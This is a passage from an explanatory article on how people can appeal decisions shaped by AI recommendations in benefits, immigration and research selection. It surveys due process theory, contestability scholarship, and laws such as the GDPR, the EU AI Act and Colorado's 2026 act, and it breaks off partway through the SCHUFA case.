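# Appealing AI recommendations in research and public administration

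## What AI recommendations are and what it means to appeal one

An AI recommendation is an output of an AI system, such as a score or a summary, meant to inform a person or office handling a case. Research funders, conferences, journals, benefit offices and immigration departments now use such outputs to sort and condense files before a person makes the final decision. The final decision is the refusal, rejection, grant or enforcement step that has an effect on someone, called the affected person. An appeal is the affected person's request that a body with power to change the outcome look at it again, and a person who makes one is an appellant.

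Recommendations are hard to appeal because they have no effect of their own. A claimant loses her benefit when an officer refuses the claim, and the score the officer saw may have determined the refusal or made no difference. For this reason, Huang and Grote (2026) cover only fully automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a philosophical account of what it takes to contest an algorithmic decision. They point out that a person who makes the final decision can misuse a sound recommendation and decide badly, or compensate for a bad one and prevent harm. An appellant would need to know both what the system recommended and what the officer did with it.

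### Where AI enters a case file

Suppose a woman with a back injury claims a disability benefit. Her file is sixty pages long and includes letters from two doctors. A real office might not use every kind of AI output in this example, but the order of events is fairly ordinary.

When a claim arrives, software compares it with other records and attaches a flag, which marks the claim for a closer look, or a score, such as an estimate of the chance that the claim is false. A high score may send the file to a fraud team. The claimant normally sees only the consequences, such as a request for bank statements or weeks without a reply. A conference can also use a flag when a paper is first submitted, and the author may learn only that the paper was desk rejected, meaning rejected before peer review.

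With some older automated systems, people could learn little about why they had been flagged. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes the American "No Fly" programme, a data-matching system that labelled some air travellers as possible terrorists without notifying them. Even its administrators could not reconstruct the basis for a match. People who know about their score may still be unable to challenge it. The Houston school district rated its teachers with an older statistical method and ended some contracts based on the ratings, while the company behind the method withheld its workings as trade secrets. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts how twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they had no meaningful way to challenge the terminations.

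The claim then joins a queue. The office has more files than its staff can handle at once, so a model ranks them, perhaps by urgency. Each file's rank depends on the other files too, which makes it harder to argue that the rank is wrong. The claimant sees a waiting time, and she cannot tell whether her file was ranked low or the office is slow. In a grant competition, the money runs out partway down the list, so a low enough rank amounts to a refusal.

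The officer who finally opens the file finds an AI summary on top of the sixty pages. If the officer relies on the summary and it omits the second doctor's letter, the officer decides a weaker claim than the one the woman made. She normally doesn't see the summary, and she is unlikely to suspect the omission because her own copy of the file is complete.

Finally, an AI system can propose an action, such as refusing a claim, and attach a draft letter. The officer can accept, change or discard the proposal. The claimant receives a letter in the officer's name and cannot tell whether the officer reached the judgment alone or approved the proposal with little scrutiny. This arrangement predates current AI. According to Citron, Florida's older rule-based benefits system recommended eligibility and benefit amounts to workers, who then finalised them.

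Citron uses Colorado's older rule-based benefits system to show how hard it can be to find an error when a worker adopts a system's result. In her example, a sixty-year-old food stamp recipient loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. A worker enters the facts, the system does not classify her as homeless (a status that can raise her allotment), and the worker adopts the result. The worker may have misread the stay with the sister, a programmer may have encoded the rule on staying with relatives wrongly, or the error may come from the answer to whether she was a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required. The recipient cannot find out which of these caused the result.

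### Appeal and the things people confuse with it

An explanation describes how an output came about but does not change the outcome. The kind most often discussed is the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with an income $5,000 higher. Such a statement can be true and easy to follow and still give no hint that the income figure in the file was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues more generally that common explanation methods offer quite limited insight into whether a decision was correct.

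Recourse is what a person could change about herself to get a better outcome next time. A rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have brought him an interview, and he goes and finds an internship. He takes the rejection as correct and plans around it. Someone who contests a decision thinks that it was wrong and wants that same decision changed. The two need different information, as Huang and Grote show. Advice on recourse has to pick out features that a person can alter, whereas a good ground for contesting is often that the output turned on something that should never have counted, such as race or age, which she mostly cannot alter. The benefit claimant whose medical letter dropped out of the summary has no use for recourse, because nothing about her needs to change. (Usage varies here. Lawyers use "recourse" for the righting of a wrong, and an Australian government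 discussion paper of 2019 used "recourse mechanisms" for avenues of appeal.)

A complaint is a report that an office behaved badly or that its system works badly. It may lead to an apology, an investigation or a reform without changing the decision. Australian administrative law separates complaints from appeals because an ombudsman can investigate faults that no single case would reveal, while review bodies exist to give individuals redress. Lyons and colleagues think designers should take note of this reason.

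A routine human check is a person's review of an AI recommendation that happens without an appeal. It differs from an appeal because the person checking has only the office's own material and hears no argument against the recommendation. That person may also be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or against one's own evidence. A check counts as meaningful human involvement only if the person doing it has the information, time and authority to depart from the recommendation, and even then the affected person has had no say. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, argued to the Australian government in 2019 that a right to human review should apply whenever AI assisted a decision, including when a human made the final one. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) quotes them in an analysis of responses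 to the discussion paper.

An appeal starts with the affected person, concerns the outcome they received rather than future ones, and goes to someone who can change it. It can have the same weaknesses as a routine check. Citron warned that officers who hear appeals may themselves presume that the computer was right, and that the usual rules against biased adjudicators would not cover this, because they concern personal connections to the parties. Contestability is broader than appeal. A decision process is contestable if affected people can dispute an outcome and have it changed when they are right.

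### The six parts of an appeal process

Lyons and colleagues took the features of Australian administrative law that let individuals challenge the government and asked what each would require of an algorithmic decision. Their list, with additions from later proposals, has six parts.

1. Notice that AI was used. The affected person has to learn that there is an outcome, that an AI recommendation contributed to it and that she can appeal; Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which presents the recommendations of a workshop on US government systems, treats notice as the prerequisite for contesting anything.
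2. Reasons. An Australian statement of reasons contains the findings on the material facts, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision, and for an opaque model it may be hard to produce one.
3. A channel, with grounds and a deadline. The appellant needs to know where to send the appeal, by when, and what she may argue, which on Lawfare's list includes legally relevant factors that the automated process left out.
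4. An appeal reviewer. This is the person or body that decides the appeal, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for impartiality and for access to the record that the provider of the system cannot take away.
5. A remedy. In Australia a merits reviewer can make a fresh decision, while a court on judicial review can only order the original decision-maker to decide again.
6. A record that feeds back into the system. If the office logs what the system produced, what the officer did with it and how the appeal ended, it can correct the system as well as the case.

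The third part raises two questions: how much evidence an appeal requires, and who has to prove what. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence that should be enough to trigger a review from the evidence that should be enough to overturn the decision. They base their account on the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. An office that demands the higher standard before it starts a review will turn away people who could have proved their case if they had seen the file. Huang and Grote leave it to the affected person to detect the error, while *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) puts the burden of proof on the operator of the system, who must show that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. These positions are compatible if the affected person only has to point out something suspicious and the office then has to justify the decision, but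 she still needs to be able to see enough to find something suspicious.

Rule-makers can specify these parts in advance or leave them open. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises a typology by the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who distinguish contestation rules from contestation standards. A rule fixes such things as notice and timelines beforehand, while a standard establishes only that people may contest and leaves the procedure to whoever runs it. Under a standard, a private company or public office may therefore design the process for challenging its own decisions.

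### Where the idea came from

European law restricted solely automated decisions as early as the Data Protection Directive of 1995. The fuller argument about procedure came from the United States, where Citron coined the term "technological due process" in 2008. Her examples were older, mostly rule-based systems for welfare, child support and air travel. She argued that these systems had denied individuals proper notice and a real hearing, and that the public had lost its say over the rules because programmers changed them while turning them into code. In Colorado, programmers altered more than nine hundred rules.

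She also explained why courts would struggle to fix this. American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. Expert testimony on a program's logic is expensive, so it will nearly always seem excessive for one claimant, even when it exposes a flaw that affects thousands of others. Her remedies included audit trails that would record the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, and training to make hearing officers aware of automation bias. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) extended the argument to scoring systems and called for meaningful opportunities to challenge adverse decisions based on a mistaken score.

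Design researchers took up the subject in 2017 and used the word "contestability" in a somewhat different sense. Hirsch and colleagues were developing a system to evaluate how psychotherapists deliver therapy, and they wanted the therapists to be able to correct its errors and record their disagreement. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, also started from professionals who use decision-support software, and they argued that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability as a policy goal. In this work the challenger is usually an expert user. Lyons and colleagues therefore proposed using "designing for contestability" for helping expert users question a system, and "designing for contestation" for giving the people it affects a way to appeal. This distinction matters for the benefit claimant because a tool that lets the officer question the summary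 helps her only if the officer chooses to use it. Marco Almada's "contestability by design" (2019) tries to involve affected people while the system is being built.

The Australian discussion paper of 2019 made contestability one of its eight principles for AI, apparently the first such framework to do so. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published responses that mentioned contestability and found no agreement on whether it was a value in itself or a means to fairness and accountability. Most respondents had in mind the review processes that already exist for human decisions. The responses came disproportionately from universities and companies, so they are weak evidence of what the people most exposed to such systems want. Laws and official principles differ on whether they cover recommendations. The right to contest in the EU's data protection regulation applies to solely automated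 decisions, while the OECD's principle on AI covers any "prediction, recommendation or decision".

### Four positions

Current opinion divides into four positions, and a forerunner of each appears among the Australian responses.

- Affected people should have a right to appeal every adverse outcome to which an AI recommendation contributed, which is close to what Thomas and Miller asked for.
- Only the final human decision should be open to appeal, on the same terms as any other decision, a view akin to that of National Australia Bank, which wanted no distinction between AI and human decision-making.
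- Developers should build systems so that people can challenge them from the inside, as the AI Now Institute suggested when it proposed designing due process into the software.
- Systematic errors call for collective remedies such as audits and group claims, because, as a forum convened by KPMG put it, the onus should not rest solely with victims.

A person can hold more than one of these views, and the disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether an affected person can learn enough about a recommendation to dispute it, whether people with good grounds appeal, and how often reviewers change the outcome in their favour (the overturn rate). It is also unclear what an appeal could correct when the AI only ordered the queue or summarised the file, since nobody may be able to tell what would have happened otherwise. Another question is whether appeals help people who did not appeal. Lawfare's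 workshop expected individual challenges to uncover systemic errors, whereas Lyons and colleagues doubt that reviewing cases one at a time will reveal a bias embedded in the algorithm.

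## The view that affected people need a right to appeal

Supporters of a general right to appeal hold that anyone who receives an unfavorable outcome should be able to challenge it if an AI recommendation contributed, even when a person made the final decision. A claimant usually cannot tell whether an officer weighed the recommendation or simply adopted it, so if her right to appeal depended on that difference, she would not know whether she had it.

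### Errors, dignity and acceptance

Supporters argue that appeals help correct errors by giving an office information it cannot get by checking its own work more often. An officer with a sixty-page file and an AI summary knows the case only from those documents. The claimant knows that she sent in a letter from her second doctor, and what it said about how long she can sit. She also has a stronger motive than anyone in the office to find a mistake. A routine human check uses neither her knowledge nor her motive, so a second official can read the same summary and miss the same letter. The argument is weaker if few wrongly refused people appeal.

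The argument from dignity would apply even to a system that made no errors. An official who refuses a disability benefit exercises power over a particular person, and on this view owes her reasons and a chance to answer them. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban connect this to a long tradition in American due process theory, in which a hearing matters for how it treats the person as well as for its effect on accuracy. But dignity gives little guidance on how extensive an appeal should be, since it could justify an oral hearing or just a letter that somebody reads.

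*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on the work of the American psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavorable ones, when authorities explain them clearly and listen to the people affected. The article concludes that accuracy alone will not make people accept AI systems that have power over them, and that they also need access to a credible review. Tyler's best-known evidence comes from interviews with Chicago residents about the police and the courts, so applying it to AI recommendations is an inference, though a reasonable one.

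Acceptance is also a risky basis for a right to appeal. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley let some students comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. Those students still rated the procedure as fairer than did students who had no say. An office could presumably get a similar effect from an appeal process that never changed an outcome. Anyone who defends appeals on the grounds of acceptance therefore also needs the argument from error, because acceptance alone would justify a sham process equally well.

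### The due process test applied to a benefit refusal

In the United States, this position has a constitutional basis. The Due Process Clause forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without fair procedure, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Supreme Court set out how to decide which procedures are fair. George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended, gave its reasons and invited further evidence. He disputed the finding in writing but lost his benefits. He could have had a full hearing afterward, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

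The Court ruled against him after weighing three things:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, together with the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguards would cost.

An officer might refuse the claimant with the back injury after reading an AI summary that left out the second doctor's letter. Her private interest is large if she has nothing else to live on. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, because recipients depended on them for food and housing. It gave Eldridge's interest less weight because disability insurance did not depend on financial need. The claimant's case is also weaker because she is applying for the first time.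 The Supreme Court has never held that applicants have a constitutionally protected interest in a benefit, although several federal appeals courts have. A current recipient whom an AI system flags for termination has a stronger claim.

The AI summary matters most to the risk of error. In 1976 the Court thought this risk fairly low, partly because disability decisions rested on doctors' standard reports and recipients could see everything the agency had relied on. Neither assumption is safe here, because the officer may not have read the doctors' letters, and a claimant who inspects her file will find both letters and no sign of trouble unless the office treats the summary as part of the file. The Court also held that procedure should reflect the risk of error across cases in general, not in rare exceptions. This helps appellants when one model handles every claim, since its faults are likely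 to recur.

The risk is harder to measure. In Eldridge's case, the reversal rates put to the Court ranged from 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that people went on to appeal to 3.3% overall. Both figures described the same programme but used different denominators. The Court said that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness. Overturn rates for AI-assisted decisions have the same problem because they leave out everyone who did not appeal.

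A calculation with invented figures helps to show which safeguards the test favours, although the Court did not weigh costs against benefits numerically. Suppose that a year's benefit is worth $12,000, that AI summaries omit decisive evidence in two of every hundred refusals, and that half of those affected would notice the omission if the office sent them the summary. Sending it would be worth 1% of $12,000, or $120 per refusal, and would cost almost nothing. An expert analysis of the model costing $30,000 would be worth at most 2% of $12,000, or $240, to a single claimant. Across 5,000 refusals, the same analysis could be worth $1.2 million, which is why Citron objected to weighing the cost of such evidence against one person's claim.

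On this reasoning, the claimant has a good case for being told that the office used AI, for receiving the summary, and for having an appeal reviewer read the original letters. She has a much weaker case for an oral hearing before the refusal or for a publicly funded expert. Lawfare supports the case for notice by citing an older Supreme Court ruling that notice must be "reasonably calculated" to let people present their objections. A refusal letter that leaves out the system's role arguably fails that standard, because it makes her less likely to raise the objection she needs to make.

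Courts have applied due process to older forms of automation. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a class action about an older, formula-based tool that set care budgets in Idaho, a federal court found that the state had violated due process, four years after the case began. One participant in Lawfare's workshop, a woman with severe physical disabilities, described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it introduced an automated assessment of need.

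The constitutional argument is narrow, however. The Due Process Clause binds governments and protects only what a person has some legal claim to. A private conference or journal can ignore it, and a researcher who applies for a discretionary grant generally has no entitlement to the money. For people in those positions, a right to appeal has to come from a statute or the organisation's own rules.

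### Four ways to design a right to contest

Kaminski and Urban wrote partly in response to American proposals that focused on checking AI systems before use and supervising them as a whole. They wanted to add an individual right to contest decisions. They classify contestation laws by whether they set fixed rules or open-ended standards, and by whether they provide only a procedure or also a substantive right that determines who should win. They illustrate the four resulting types with existing processes.

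- American copyright law has a detailed procedure. A platform takes material down when a copyright holder complains, the user can send a counter-notice, and the platform then has to restore the material within a set number of days unless the copyright holder sues.
- The right to contest in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an open-ended procedure, which each organisation works out for itself.
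- American credit card disputes combine a detailed procedure with a substantive right. The law defines a billing error, sets deadlines for both sides and stops the card issuer from collecting the disputed amount in the meantime.
- The EU's "right to be forgotten" combines an open-ended procedure with a substantive right. The law lists the grounds on which a person can have data erased, and a search engine decides how to handle the requests.

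The card dispute is the easiest of these to use, because a cardholder knows what she has to show and what happens if she is right. Under a procedure that doesn't specify these things, an appellant can argue her case but doesn't know what would count as winning. This matters less for the disability claimant, who can argue from the definition of disability in benefits law. An author whose paper a conference rejected has no comparable definition of an acceptable paper, so an open-ended right to contest the decision would help the author much less than it helps the claimant.

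### What six laws and directives provide

Most of the instruments in force or forthcoming resemble open-ended procedures more than the card dispute. They differ on whether they cover AI recommendations that a person then adopts.

| Instrument | Covers a recommendation that a person adopts? | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Generally no; solely automated decisions only | Yes, under other articles | Information about the logic involved | Yes | Right to contest; result unspecified |
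| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for listed high-risk uses | Yes, under Article 26 | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | No | None of its own |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Only without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | No detailed content | Yes | Right to contest; result unspecified |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes | Before the decision | Yes, scaled to impact | Human final decision at the two highest impact levels | Whatever challenge already exists |
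| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, if a principal basis for the decision | No individual notice | No individual reasons | Yes, "when appropriate" | Chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Yes, if it materially influences the decision | Before and after the decision | Role of the technology | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Reconsideration |

Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies when an organisation relies on a contract or a person's explicit consent to make a solely automated decision. It gives that person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where legislation authorises the decision, as it usually would in a benefit office, that legislation must contain suitable safeguards, so a claimant's position depends on national law. The EU Court of Justice has extended the article somewhat by treating a credit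 score as a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. An organisation normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about their request, and can extend this by two months.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the opening of Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions, where the present text gives people a right not to be subject to them. It would also settle a dispute about contracts by letting a company count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The safeguards in paragraph 3 would remain, so the proposal would affect how often people need to contest such decisions more than their means of doing so.

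Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closer to the general right that supporters want, because it covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, including decisions made by people. An affected person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or help to examine visa and asylum applications, but it does not mention the selection of papers or research grants. The article gives no right to a second decision, so an appellant can use the explanation only to prepare an appeal under some other law.

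It is unclear when she can start to rely on Article 86. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing those duties, so one can argue that its own date did not move. But December 2027 is the safer date to plan on, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter, and until they apply a claimant may struggle to show that the article covers her.

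The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22, and its provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to make significant decisions by purely automated means, with tighter limits on decisions that use health data or other sensitive categories. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules could cover decisions by an officer who approves everything the system proposes.

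The Act also removed a more specific procedure. Under a 2018 provision, a body that made a solely automated decision authorised by law had to notify the affected person in writing, who then had a month to request reconsideration. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, Parliament replaced a contestation rule with a standard, although ministers can restore some of the detail by regulation.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, defines an automated decision system as technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement. This includes a system whose assessment an immigration officer adopts. Departments must give notice before a decision and a meaningful explanation afterwards, in detail that depends on the system's impact level. For a refusal, the explanation can include the system's output and how to interpret it, which is more than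 most of the other instruments offer. At the two highest of the four impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

Canada's directive is weak on remedies. It requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision, but relies on existing ways to do so. Someone refused a visitor visa cannot appeal to a tribunal and can only seek judicial review, for which they must first apply for the Federal Court's permission. A good explanation helps them write that application but does not make the court more accessible.

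In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to give people affected by "high-impact" AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies may use their existing appeal processes. The memorandum replaced a 2024 one that required notice as well as human consideration and remedies, according to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. M-25-21 has no general requirement that agencies notify individuals, so a claimant can be able to appeal but not know to ask about the AI recommendation.

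### Colorado's law and its unfinished rules

Colorado's scheme is the most detailed and least settled of these. In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a 2024 AI act. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 that automated technology materially influences, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, education and public benefits. Within thirty days of an adverse outcome, the company must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

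The affected person can then request correction of inaccurate data and a human review of the decision. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors. The review is an appeal rather than a routine human check because it happens only on request. These conditions match most of what supporters mean by a meaningful appeal.

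The act has some large gaps, though. The duty to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can have a wrong employment date corrected but has to use the human review to challenge the score. Companies may withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so, and they need not disclose anything that would compromise a legally required fraud prevention programme. Someone who lost a service because of a fraud flag could therefore have very little information to support an appeal.

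The act also does not seem to help people refused by a public office. It lists public benefits among its areas, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law considers state and local governments to be outside the act and only encourages them to comply. On that reading, the disability claimant would have no rights under the act against a state agency.

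The department's interim draft rules of 6 October 2026 tried to make it easier to show that a recommendation influenced a decision. According to Mondaq, the draft would presume material influence when the decision is consistent with a score, ranking or recommendation that the decision-maker reviewed or that the company used to screen what the decision-maker saw. The company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence. This puts the burden on the company, which holds the records. But the company also first decides whether it owes the person a notice, and a person who gets no notice is unlikely to invoke the presumption.

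The department adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. As of 27 November, the rules still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general, filing with the secretary of state, and a twenty-day wait after publication, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The AI company xAI has also challenged the act in federal court. It has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the act, and the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. People's rights under the act may therefore take effect in January 2027 before anyone can enforce them.

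### Whether people could use these rights

Critics of this position, and some of its supporters, doubt that an affected person could do much with such rights. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on Colorado's interim draft, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026). A rejected job applicant learns that the employer considered "employment information", which gives the applicant nothing to investigate. If the applicant instead learns that they were rejected because the record showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, they can check the record, ask whether the employer applied the requirement correctly, or dispute what the employer inferred.

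The first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), was published in August. It would have required companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and it included sample wording. In one sample letter, a homebuyer learns that her income is above the programme's limit of $75,000, which she can check against her payslips. In another, a student learns that she will receive only half her tuition because of her income, her bank statements and her school grades. The department offered both letters as examples of compliance, although the student cannot tell which of the three counted against her, or by how much.

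By October the interim draft no longer included the separate duty to state principal reasons, according to Mondaq, although the phrase remained in several examples. Thornhill asked the department for reasons specific to the decision, and for a distinction between the factors behind the system's output and the company's reasons for acting on it. An applicant needs to know both, because a score of 82 might be based on a wrong address, or it might be accurate but irrelevant to whether she can do the job.

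The August draft would have given people more access to the recommendation itself than most laws do. Where a score was a principal reason for the outcome, the company would have had to disclose the score, the personal data behind it, and each source of that data, down to the individual broker or school. The draft also addressed a common complaint about opaque models. A company could not lawfully have used a system for such decisions if it could not explain how the system had influenced them. Lawfare's workshop similarly recommended that government agencies avoid techniques incompatible with contestability when they make decisions about individuals.

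An appellant with good reasons still depends on the quality of the review. The GDPR and the UK Act provide for human intervention but do not describe it in detail. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities adds that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including what the appellant supplies. Colorado's interim draft was more thorough. According to Mondaq, it would protect reviewers from steering and retaliation, and require them to consider the appellant's individual circumstances and finish within 45 days.

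The act would also forbid covered automated technology from performing the review, but would allow tools that only summarise or organise the material. If a summary left out someone's evidence the first time, a summary used in the appeal could leave it out again. The requirement to consider relevant primary evidence should prevent this, provided that appeal reviewers take it to mean reading the original documents. The act also excludes tools used solely to summarise from its definition of automated decision-making technology, so a faulty summary alone might never trigger the right to review.

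Cost is the usual reason for limiting review, and it is a legitimate concern. The August draft gives the example of an employer that uses a system to choose ten of 87 applicants for interview, which leaves 77 with an adverse outcome. If a large share of them asked for reconsideration, the employer could lose much of the time it had saved. Colorado requires review only where it is commercially reasonable. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules direct companies to consider the potential harm to the person, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence.

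That burden of proof would help the applicant more if they could force the company to meet it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure and review duties, and if a violation looks fixable, the company normally gets sixty days to fix it before the attorney general takes action. The legislature set aside $46,190 and four-tenths of a full-time post for the Department of Law to implement the act in the 2026–27 financial year. With those resources, the department can pursue a few bad patterns of conduct but will rarely look into a single refusal to review a decision.

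The objection is therefore strong where an AI law is the appellant's only source of rights, and weaker where she already has an ordinary appeal. A disability claimant can usually appeal a refusal under benefits law, to someone with power to award the benefit. She lacks the AI summary, however, and a duty to disclose it would let her point to the missing letter. By contrast, a researcher whose paper a conference has desk rejected has, in most cases, only whatever appeal the organisers choose to offer. Canada's directive and the American memorandum do not bind private conferences, Colorado's act does not list paper selection among the areas it covers, and data protection law would help only if no person had played a real part in the rejection.

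## The view that only the final human decision should be open to appeal

Lawyers have long distinguished a decision from the steps that lead up to it, and people who hold this view count AI recommendations among the steps. They think a claimant who loses her benefit should appeal that decision, to the same body and on the same grounds as if the office had used no AI. She could still argue that the AI's recommendation was wrong, but only to show that the decision was wrong.

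### The case for a single appeal

A recommendation has no effect on anyone until somebody acts on it. Suppose software in a benefit office flags 1,000 claims, and officers investigate them and refuse 50. A right to appeal the flags would let the other 950 people appeal even though the office paid them. Some will have waited longer for their money, but they can complain about the delay without a new kind of appeal.

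A single appeal also keeps responsibility with a named official. An officer who signs a refusal has to defend it on the evidence, and if the evidence does not support it, she cannot blame a bad summary. If the recommendation could be appealed separately, the officer could blame the system, and its supplier could reply that she was free to disagree with the recommendation.

Ordinary appeals can correct an AI error that nobody has identified. If the claimant with the back injury appeals to a tribunal that reads both doctors' letters, she can win without proving that the summary omitted one of them. This works only if there is an appeal and the reviewer decides the case afresh from the original documents.

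A second appeal process would add cost and delay. The office would need staff and deadlines for it, and would have to either postpone the final decision while someone disputed a score or risk contradictory results. It would also have to define AI, and appellants would spend time arguing about whether a particular spreadsheet or search tool met the definition.

Courts treat other preliminary steps in much the same way. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, people generally cannot challenge a federal agency's preliminary step by itself, but a court that reviews the final action can review that step too. When IBM tried to challenge the European Commission's opening of a competition case against it, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 1981 that IBM had to wait for the final decision and could raise any defects in the earlier steps then.

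### What the law counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR fits this view because it covers only solely automated decisions. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, older guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects. If an officer considers an AI recommendation and then genuinely decides, the affected person cannot contest the result under Article 22 but keeps any ordinary right of appeal.

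A Canadian Federal Court judge reached a similar result by different reasoning in *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, had applied for a work permit in a category aimed at entrepreneurs. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused the application in March 2022 because she or he was not satisfied that Haghshenas would leave Canada at the end of his stay. Haghshenas argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence, specifically a program called Chinook.

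Justice Brown rejected the argument. According to BC Injury Law, he accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. The court had to decide whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable, following *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada's leading case on reviewing officials' decisions. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* quotes his conclusion that the use of AI was "irrelevant" and his warning that any other approach would "elevate process over substance".

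Chinook may not have been AI. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing from the Canadian immigration department, describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from the department's main case system and does not use AI. The department also says Chinook does not recommend decisions, according to the IBA's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. *Haghshenas* is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat an actual AI recommendation. But it shows an advantage of a single appeal, since the judge could decide the case without settling what Chinook was.

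His approach would still help some people whose evidence an AI summary left out. Under *Vavilov*, a court can set aside a decision if the official failed to account for the evidence. An applicant could point to a letter in the file that the official did not address in the reasons, and would not need to mention the summary.

An influence that left no trace in the reasons is harder to challenge. In *Ocran*, a 2022 challenge to a study permit refusal, the Federal Court had to consider whether the record was deficient without the Chinook spreadsheets, which the department had not kept. CILA reports that the court dismissed the case on other grounds and left the question open. A judge can hardly assess what an officer relied on if the office has deleted it. Applicants cannot count on learning about the tool in court either. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*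 discusses *Mehrara*, a 2024 case that also involved Chinook, and sums up what applicants were entitled to know about such tools as "not much at all".

### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

The most serious legal challenge to this view in Europe is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling of the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it disclosed her credit score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so she sued, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether Article 22 of the GDPR covered the score.

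SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The CJEU rejected this in several steps.

1. It divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.
2. It read "decision" broadly. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure", and the court held that the term could cover the calculation of a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
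3. It found that SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling OQ.
4. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of what happened next. A low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", so the score itself had a significant effect on the applicant.
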